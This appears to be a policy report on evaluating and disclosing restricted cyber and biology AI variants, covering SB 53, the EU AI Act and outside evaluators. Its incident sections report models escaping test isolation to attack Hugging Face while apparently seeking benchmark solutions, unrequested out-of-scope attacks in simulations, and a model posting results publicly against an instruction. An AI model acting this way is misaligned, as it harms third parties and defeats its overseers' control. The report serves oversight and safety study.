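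The researchers also asked what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. They estimated the share of puzzles solved within k attempts with this formula:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

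According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither tuned version reached the High threshold. OpenAI published the original model and kept the tuned versions private.

### How far to trust the result

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The comparison with o3 supports the conclusion only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

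METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's table lists eight as adopted and one more, on the criteria for High, as only partly addressed. The review improved the study. For example, METR asked for training data more like the protocol test, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the true worst case could be higher. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model fairly simple tools, did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and had a limited budget. One of the more realistic routes to harm from a specialised variant is a biology company heavily retraining the model and then publishing the result, and METR notes that the study did not cover this.

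Other choices made gpt-oss look more capable relative to its rivals. The researchers did not tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so its measured lead is probably larger than it would be if attackers tuned all the models. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little to existing risk. However, the researchers acknowledge that a series of releases could each add little risk but together raise it considerably.

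The 2025 study's finding that cybersecurity training made little difference to gpt-oss is a poor guide to current models. In June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored about 50% higher than its base model on exploit writing, although part of that gain may reflect fewer refusals. This fits the researchers' explanation that gpt-oss was limited by a general weakness at long tasks. If that is right, specialised training should add more to a model that already handles such tasks well.

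### The costs of building a dangerous version

Building the tuned versions of gpt-oss created little new danger, because anyone with enough money could soon have made their own from the published weights. But the worst-case variant of a private model may be the only one of its kind, and someone who stole it would not need the expertise, data and computing that went into training it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful models can endanger the public while a company is still developing them or using them internally. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this risk. During development, it requires security controls for a model that reaches the High threshold and further safeguards for one that reaches Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A worst-case variant that crossed either threshold should fall under the same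 rules.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI introduced such controls in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It tightened the protection and encryption of the model's weights, isolated its test environments and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. A developer can further reduce the risk of theft by deleting a worst-case variant after testing, but it then has to repeat the training if someone questions the result.

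Strong protection of the weights does not stop a model from doing damage during the test itself. That is what happened in July 2026.

### Test incidents in 2026

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were working on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced cyber refusals. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that they gained internet access and were trying to obtain solutions to the benchmark. METR, which investigated the attack, judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. On either account, nobody had asked them to carry out the attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

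After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic announced that some of its models had also got into real systems during tests, Free Press Journal reports. According to Anadolu Agency, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three organisations in tests that Anthropic had misconfigured.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since measured similar behaviour in a simulation that put no real systems at risk. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

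### Did reduced refusals cause the incidents?

Reduced refusals probably contributed to the Hugging Face attack, but they do not fully explain it. A model with its normal refusals might have declined the exploit tasks and so never begun the attack. Training that makes a model more willing to write exploits may also make it more willing to use them where it should not. However, refusals mainly affect how a model responds to a user's request, and no user requested the attack.

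Faulty isolation was a more direct cause. With no route to the internet, the models could not have reached Hugging Face, however willing or skilled they were. The word "misconfigured" suggests that faulty isolation was also a more direct cause in Anthropic's tests. General capability mattered too, since a weaker model would not have found the flaws that let it out.

Two incidents outside cyber testing support this view. OpenAI says a new model, built to work towards a goal for long periods, often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In a test of how efficiently it could train a small language model, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required. In September 2026 another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training because of a network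 misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The UK result supports the same conclusion. Switching off a classifier doesn't change a model's weights, so it removes something that might have blocked the attack but doesn't prompt the model to start one. Astra, the more capable of the two models, also had a rate nearly five times Sol's. Two models are too few to show that capability caused the difference, because their training differed in other ways too.

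GPT-6 Cyber refuses far less than Astra but almost never left its scope in OpenAI's honeypot test, which is further evidence that reduced refusals need not lead to unauthorised attacks. The best way to find out how much the refusals mattered in July would be to repeat the same test with normal and reduced refusals, inside a network with no way out.

OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape containment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

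OpenAI checked the monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay probably overstates how well the system works. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

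Avoiding worst-case variants would not have prevented the July attack. The models had reduced refusals, which OpenAI's framework calls for in ordinary capability tests, and there is no indication that OpenAI had trained them to be as dangerous as possible. A worst-case cyber variant would need at least as much isolation and monitoring as these models need, and probably more.

### Cheaper substitutes

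Removing a model's refusals is the most useful first step. It takes one extra stage of training, and in the gpt-oss study it accounted for much of the improvement in biology. It reveals little about a model that rarely refuses, as the cyber results showed, and it doesn't show any skill that further training would add.

Counting every refusal as a correct answer takes even less work, because it requires no new model. But a specialised variant can exceed this adjusted score, since further training may also fix answers that the base model gets wrong.

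Small-scale tuning gives a rough measure of the skill that training adds. A developer could tune a smaller model from the same family, or train the real model briefly and track its score. A steep rise would justify a longer run, and a flat score would be somewhat reassuring. Neither method is dependable, because small models are a poor guide to large ones and a short run may stop just before a skill appears.

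Experts can estimate what further training would add by reading a model's answers and the details of its training. Working from this kind of material, METR's reviewers spotted weaknesses in OpenAI's elicitation that OpenAI then fixed. But finding a flaw in a test is easier than predicting a score, so developers should be cautious about relying on expert predictions until someone has compared a good number of them with the results of actual training.

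A developer can also skip the measurement and assume the worst. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards in August 2026 before it had finished testing the model, and confirmed the Critical rating about three weeks later. Assuming the worst is safe if the safeguards are good enough, but it delays useful work, and the developer doesn't learn how much more dangerous a specialised version would be.

The full test is worth its risk mainly if the result could change a decision. A High result for gpt-oss would have been a strong reason not to publish its weights. The test would matter less for GPT-6 Cyber, which already has OpenAI's highest rating, although the result might still help in designing safeguards. The case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates it High, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol to sell rather than to find its limits, already seems close to Critical. A worst-case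 version of Sol could show whether someone who stole the model could bring it to Critical.

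## What do developers have to disclose about variants the public cannot use?

Developers have to disclose fairly little about these variants, and what they choose to publish varies widely. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own system card but launched GPT-5.6-Cyber with only an announcement. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it offers customers a substantially modified model. The developer decides which modifications are substantial. If it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish a report and only has to send the state a confidential summary.

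### What developers have published

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in the table below, are the same Anthropic model with two levels of safeguards.

| Model | Main document | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Announcement | June 2025, after agencies had begun using it |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Announcement | 7 May 2026, with the limited preview |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Its own system card | 3 June 2026, with the release |
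| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One system card for both | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Announcement, with a card promised for later | 10 August 2026, after some customers had early access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Announcement and its own system card | 5 November 2026, with the release |

A joint card makes sense for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if readers can tell which safeguards were on in each test. A joint card for Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber would need separate capability results because their weights differ.

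OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised card for GPT-5.6-Cyber by mid-November, more than three months after launch, although a card released without publicity would be easy to miss. Meanwhile, it opened the model to all Daybreak Red customers.

On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable model than GPT-5.6-Cyber, with a link to its system card. A developer can evidently have a card ready when it releases a restricted cyber model. Some of what the missing card for GPT-5.6-Cyber might have covered also came out that day, including how often the model attacked a service outside its authorised scope. By then, early customers had been using GPT-5.6-Cyber for at least 87 days.

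### Public models get more documentation

OpenAI has documented modest updates to its public models more fully than it documented GPT-5.6-Cyber. When it updated the GPT-5.6 models in August, OpenAI published a separate safety document with new tests of how the models treat users under 18. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest.

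In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered another general model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, deceiving users, respecting warnings and the honeypot test of out-of-scope attacks. The GPT-5.6-Cyber announcement did not include a result for the honeypot test.

The July card for the GPT-5.6 family gives some idea of what else customers were missing. OpenAI found that the family was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, though the rates were low. Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 on a test of resistance to attacks hidden in search results and the output of other software. A security model constantly reads code and web pages written by strangers, and retraining Sol could have raised or lowered the score, so customers need the same figure for their own model.

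The July card also explains Sol's cyber rating. Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI reported only that the variant fell short of Critical. It gave no result for the same kind of complete attack, so readers can't tell how close the variant came to that rating.

A restricted variant can have a shorter card than its base model. Repeating the July card's health tests for a tool that writes exploits would make little sense. A short addendum, like the separate results OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5 Pro, would have been enough for GPT-5.6-Cyber if it covered compliance and behaviour as an agent.

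### One variant under two laws

Suppose a large developer trains a cyber variant from one of its most powerful models. It could sell the variant to 200 vetted security firms, keep it in-house or supply it to a US national security agency. The table shows what the developer would have to report in each case under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

| Who uses the variant | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
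|---|---|---|
| 200 vetted firms | Public report, if the variant is new or substantially modified | Confidential report to the EU's AI Office, if the developer sells it in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice |
| Only the developer's staff | Confidential summaries to the state | Probably nothing during testing; less clear for routine use |
| A US national security agency | Public report in principle, with redactions | Probably nothing |

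California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law covers frontier models. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A variant of a frontier model is therefore over the limit however little training the developer adds.

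A developer might argue that a specialised variant is no longer a foundation model, because the law defines one as "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The argument would be weak for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, since OpenAI describes its abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's. It would be stronger for a model that handles only DNA sequences.

### Selling to 200 firms

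Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The 200 firms are third parties, so the developer has deployed the variant even though the public can't use it. The variant would count as deployed even if it had only one customer, and vetting the customers doesn't change that.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the report for smaller developers as less stringent. A smaller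 developer could therefore sell a variant as dangerous as a large developer's without publishing any risk results.

The law's weak point is that it doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. One developer could count any change in refusals as substantial, while another could count only a large gain in capability. Under the second definition, a variant like the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less, might not need a new report.

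The law also links the report to changes in the model rather than in the safeguards around it. A developer that removes its classifiers for approved customers, as OpenAI does in Daybreak Blue, could argue that it hasn't modified the model. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a harder case because it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, though OpenAI did publish an addendum for it.

The law makes an exception when a developer gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which lets outside testers start work before the developer has written its report. A developer could describe a long customer trial as an evaluation, but that label shouldn't decide the matter, since the law refers to the primary purpose of the access. A firm that pays for the variant and runs it on its clients' systems is using it rather than mainly evaluating it, even if the developer calls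 the release a preview.

### Does the GPT-5.6-Cyber announcement meet the law?

The law lets a developer put the required information in any larger document, which does not have to be called a system card. The August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber could therefore count as the model's transparency report if it contained every required item. OpenAI covered some of the items.

| Required information | In the August announcement |
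|---|---|
| Release date | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes |
| Restrictions on use | Yes |
| Languages supported | No |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | No |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | A cyber rating and a brief explanation |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | No |

These gaps do not prove that OpenAI broke the law. It may have published the missing items elsewhere, or decided under its framework that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not substantially modified. That decision would be hard to defend, because OpenAI trained the model both to gain new skills and to refuse less.

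OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of trusted customers before the announcement, and it says they used the model to speed up their defensive work. Whether this early access counted as deployment depends on its main purpose. If the main purpose was to help with that work, OpenAI deployed the model when those customers got it, and any report was due by then. If it was to collect feedback on an unfinished product, the exception for evaluation probably applies. OpenAI has not published the terms of the access.

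### Which risks count as catastrophic

SB 53 requires less about cybersecurity than it first appears to. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
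- carry out a cyberattack, or commit a crime such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A biology variant that helps someone make a weapon fits this definition, even if that person directs every step. A cyber variant that writes exploits for a human hacker probably does not, however much damage the hacker does, because a person oversees the attack. The law doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so a variant that works for a day after a single instruction from a hacker may or may not fit.

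Misuse by a dishonest customer is one of the main dangers of a restricted cyber model, but a developer could leave much of this danger out of the risk summary. OpenAI's own framework is broader because it rates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks whether or not a human is in charge. SB 53 does not require other developers to do the same.

The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form. A developer could rely on this exclusion for a biology variant that repeats textbook material, but hardly for one with the hands-on laboratory knowledge that OpenAI tests using unpublished protocols.

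### Keeping the variant in-house

If the developer cancels the sale and gives the variant only to its own staff, it does not have to publish a transparency report, because no third party has access. The developer must still explain in its public framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must also describe how it reviews risk before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights. These are general rules, and the framework does not have to reveal that the cyber variant exists.

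A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. Because the duty covers "any assessment", it is unclear what the office would receive about a variant that the developer never assessed separately from its base model. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

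A developer's internal use of a model can be risky. OpenAI has used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure its own systems, including those it uses to train AI models. Help Net Security reports that, in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten its network security. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6 Cyber in-house, SB 53 would not have required it to tell the public about the tests or the model.

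The same applies to a model that a developer decides not to release. In September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a general model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. The public knew about the problem because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

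### Reporting incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not the model is public. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of the cyber variant's weights would not be reportable under this law unless it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

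It is also unclear whether the law covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. No one appears to have died or been hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The only clause that might still apply covers models that deceive their developer to undermine its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing exploit writing, so the exclusion probably would not apply. The case would depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI or only broke through its controls.

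OpenAI has set itself a faster and more public timetable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a process in which any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. One of the first six disclosures was about an unreleased model and might never have become public under SB 53. However, OpenAI decides which incidents qualify and could drop the process at any time.

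From 1 January 2027, California will also publish an annual report on the critical incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which developer or model was involved.

### Models for government

A government agency is presumably a third party, so supplying it with a substantially modified model would count as deployment under SB 53. The law has no general exception for government customers, but it excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and allows developers to redact a published report to protect national security.

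Together, these provisions could leave very little in a public report on a model like Claude Gov. The developer could ignore the risk from an agency's lawful operations and redact much of the rest. It would still have to consider other dangers, such as a thief using the model to make a biological weapon, because that is not federal activity. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, so the developer could leave out less about a version for a foreign intelligence service.

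Anthropic announced Claude Gov about seven months before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not apply to the original release. It could apply to a new or substantially modified version supplied since January 2026.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the releases discussed here. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

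The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market by supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. Selling the cyber variant to 200 firms would count if some of them were in the EU, but not if all of them were American firms using it in the United States.

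Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer's later training is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the cyber variant would not automatically be a new model. A customer that retrains someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a customer could greatly weaken a model's refusals without taking on those duties.

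OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before releasing it, and update the report when the risks change materially. They publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about a restricted variant.

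The Code also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring an outside check. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they cannot find anyone suitable. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators and report how far it involved them, but the developer can comply without involving any. ZwillGen notes that the law leaves out the annual third-party audits proposed in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

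The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its introductory notes suggest that purely internal use is also exempt if it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A cyber variant that protects the servers behind a chatbot might be essential to that product, so it is unclear whether routine internal use is exempt.

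The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion refers to systems rather than models, so it may not cover a general-purpose model that a developer adapts for an intelligence agency. A model supplied only to a US agency would probably not be on the EU market anyway.

### Reasons for withholding results

Security is the best reason to keep some details private. Attackers could use a full report on GPT-6 Cyber to learn how to exploit software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores on the test unreliable.

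However, OpenAI has shown that it can publish useful results without these details. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI had given maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Those numbers help a reader judge the model without revealing how to attack Linux. In biology, OpenAI publishes scores from a troubleshooting test and explains how experts wrote it, but keeps the questions private. It could likewise publish the number of advanced cyber requests, their broad categories and the grading rules.

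Trade secrecy is a weaker reason not to disclose, because a refusal rate reveals little about the training data and methods a developer wants to protect. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers who see a redaction at least know that something is missing, which they couldn't know if the developer published nothing.

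Classified work justifies more secrecy, because an intelligence agency's requests, and even the subjects on which its model refuses less, could reveal what the agency is working on. But if Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as Anthropic's public models, as the company claims, Anthropic could probably publish Claude Gov's results too, without mentioning any classified task.

Confidential reports to regulators address only some of these concerns. The developer writes the summary, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. A state emergency office may also be unable to receive classified details. A confidential report doesn't help the variant's customers, who need to know how often the variant acts outside its scope before they connect it to a network.

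Developers could give those customers a fuller report under a confidentiality agreement. If a developer trusts a firm with a model that writes exploits, it can presumably trust the firm with that model's test results too. Where the concern is an unpatched flaw, delaying publication may be enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, includes publication and responsible disclosure periods in its rules for outside assessors working inside the company.

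## How can outsiders test a model they cannot obtain?

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a restricted variant. They can seek it through a government institute, a contract, a customer programme or, since September 2026, a promised place inside the company. Developers have given outside testers considerable access to general models in these ways. It is unclear whether any independent body has measured the dangerous capabilities of a variant trained specifically for cybersecurity or biology.

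### What an evaluator needs

| An evaluator needs | Without it, the evaluator cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The exact variant | How capable the variant is, or how often it refuses |
| A setting with safeguards off | What a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do |
| The setting customers use | How often a customer would get harmful help |
| The base model, under the same conditions | Whether the specialised training caused a result |
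| Enough computing and time | Whether the model lacks a skill or ran out of attempts |
| The weights | What further training could add |
| The training data | Whether a high score reflects skill or practice on similar questions |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) | Whether the model recognised the test and behaved differently |

Refusals can leave an evaluator with very little to measure. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than a newer OpenAI model that SecureBio was testing before release.

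Evaluators learn little about what customers will experience by testing a model with its safeguards off. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings tested. Testing the complete product is more relevant but less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, points out that testing a whole system rather than a model alone adds sources of variation.

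Measuring rare behaviour takes a lot of computing. GPT-6 Cyber attacked an out-of-scope service in 0.07% of OpenAI's honeypot runs. To show with 95% confidence that such a rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs with no attacks, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. If each run took an hour, running six at a time, day and night, would take about three weeks.

Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for at most about three weeks before its release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It also describes good technical access. At least one tester could use the model with its filters off, and at least one could use a helpful-only version or the base model.

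*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, and know little about the model. AL2 gives them partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about it, and AL3 gives them full access and comprehensive information. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are an attempt to do so.

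Outsiders could answer more of the important questions about a specialised variant if they had simple access to both the variant and its base model, with safeguards on and off, than if they had full access to the base model alone.

### Government institutes and contracted evaluators

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models for national security risks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes early access, joint tests of safeguards against biological misuse, and quick exchanges about fixing the flaws found.

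One of these tests shows why testers need enough time. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. A shorter test would have stopped at that conclusion, but after further analysis CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

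Government testers can also get models with weaker safeguards, as the UK institute did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off. Astra is the base model of GPT-6 Cyber, so the results are a useful baseline for any test of GPT-6 Cyber itself.

Contracted evaluators sometimes get access to models that no customer can use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product releases.

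This arrangement could cover a variant that a developer keeps for itself. But a request for the "most capable" model may miss a cyber variant that is weaker in general and much less likely to refuse to write exploits. To find such a variant, METR would need a list of every model in internal use.

In August 2025, rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A rival has the necessary skill and computing power, but it is also the company a developer most wants to keep a private variant from.

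### Tests of specialised variants

SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific helped with the questions used to test GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its card reports no independent test of dangerous capability. OpenAI's May announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber describes feedback from security companies but doesn't name an outside safety evaluator. Outsiders could still have tested either model confidentially.

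For GPT-Rosalind-6, there is some indirect evidence, because SecureBio tested Astra, which has the same weights. That test doesn't reveal how often GPT-Rosalind-6 complies.

Other outside tests concern general models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. Running the same prompts on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would provide the figure missing from its card. In November, Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described a test by Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone.

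### Testing as a customer

Unlike most evaluators, a vetted customer uses the same system as other customers. A security firm with Daybreak Red access, for example, could compare GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on the same requests. The firm still would not be able to turn off every safeguard, and its contract might not let it publish the results.

Independent researchers may not qualify as customers. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview was for defenders of critical infrastructure, which excluded researchers with no network to defend. An institute that studies AI safety could apply for GPT-Rosalind by proposing biosecurity research, but OpenAI designed that model's access programme for life-sciences organisations.

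The academic plan for US university laboratories doesn't include API access. A laboratory can ask questions by hand or in OpenAI's own tools, but running a test with thousands of automated prompts would be difficult.

Testing refusals can also look like misuse. A researcher has to make weapons requests to find out whether GPT-Rosalind refuses them, and the laboratory could lose its access as a result. The researcher would need a written exemption before starting.

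The rules on publication are less clear. OpenAI's guidance limits approved customers to internal work by authorised staff, but doesn't say whether they may publish refusal rates. Infobae reports that customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments or publications. Requiring a quality check doesn't ban publication, but a cautious university lawyer might still want OpenAI's written permission.

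### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could look at training records and talk to staff, and might learn about variants that the companies have never announced.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue against such arrangements because an evaluator with other business to lose may hesitate to criticise. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. In October, it was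 still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
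| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will also publish some |

These assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, not on how much a cyber or biology variant could help an attacker. They could still reveal problems that a variant inherits from its base model. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

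The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

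Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. The pilots improve on a few weeks of testing before release, but they do not fulfil the September promise.

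### Control over timing, scope and publication

A developer can influence an evaluation without changing any results by providing the model late, limiting the questions or keeping the findings private. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that access in Apollo's pilot covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties.

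Apollo Research negotiated an agreement that OpenAI would not withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, and that Apollo could explain publicly how any restriction affected its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that.

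The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

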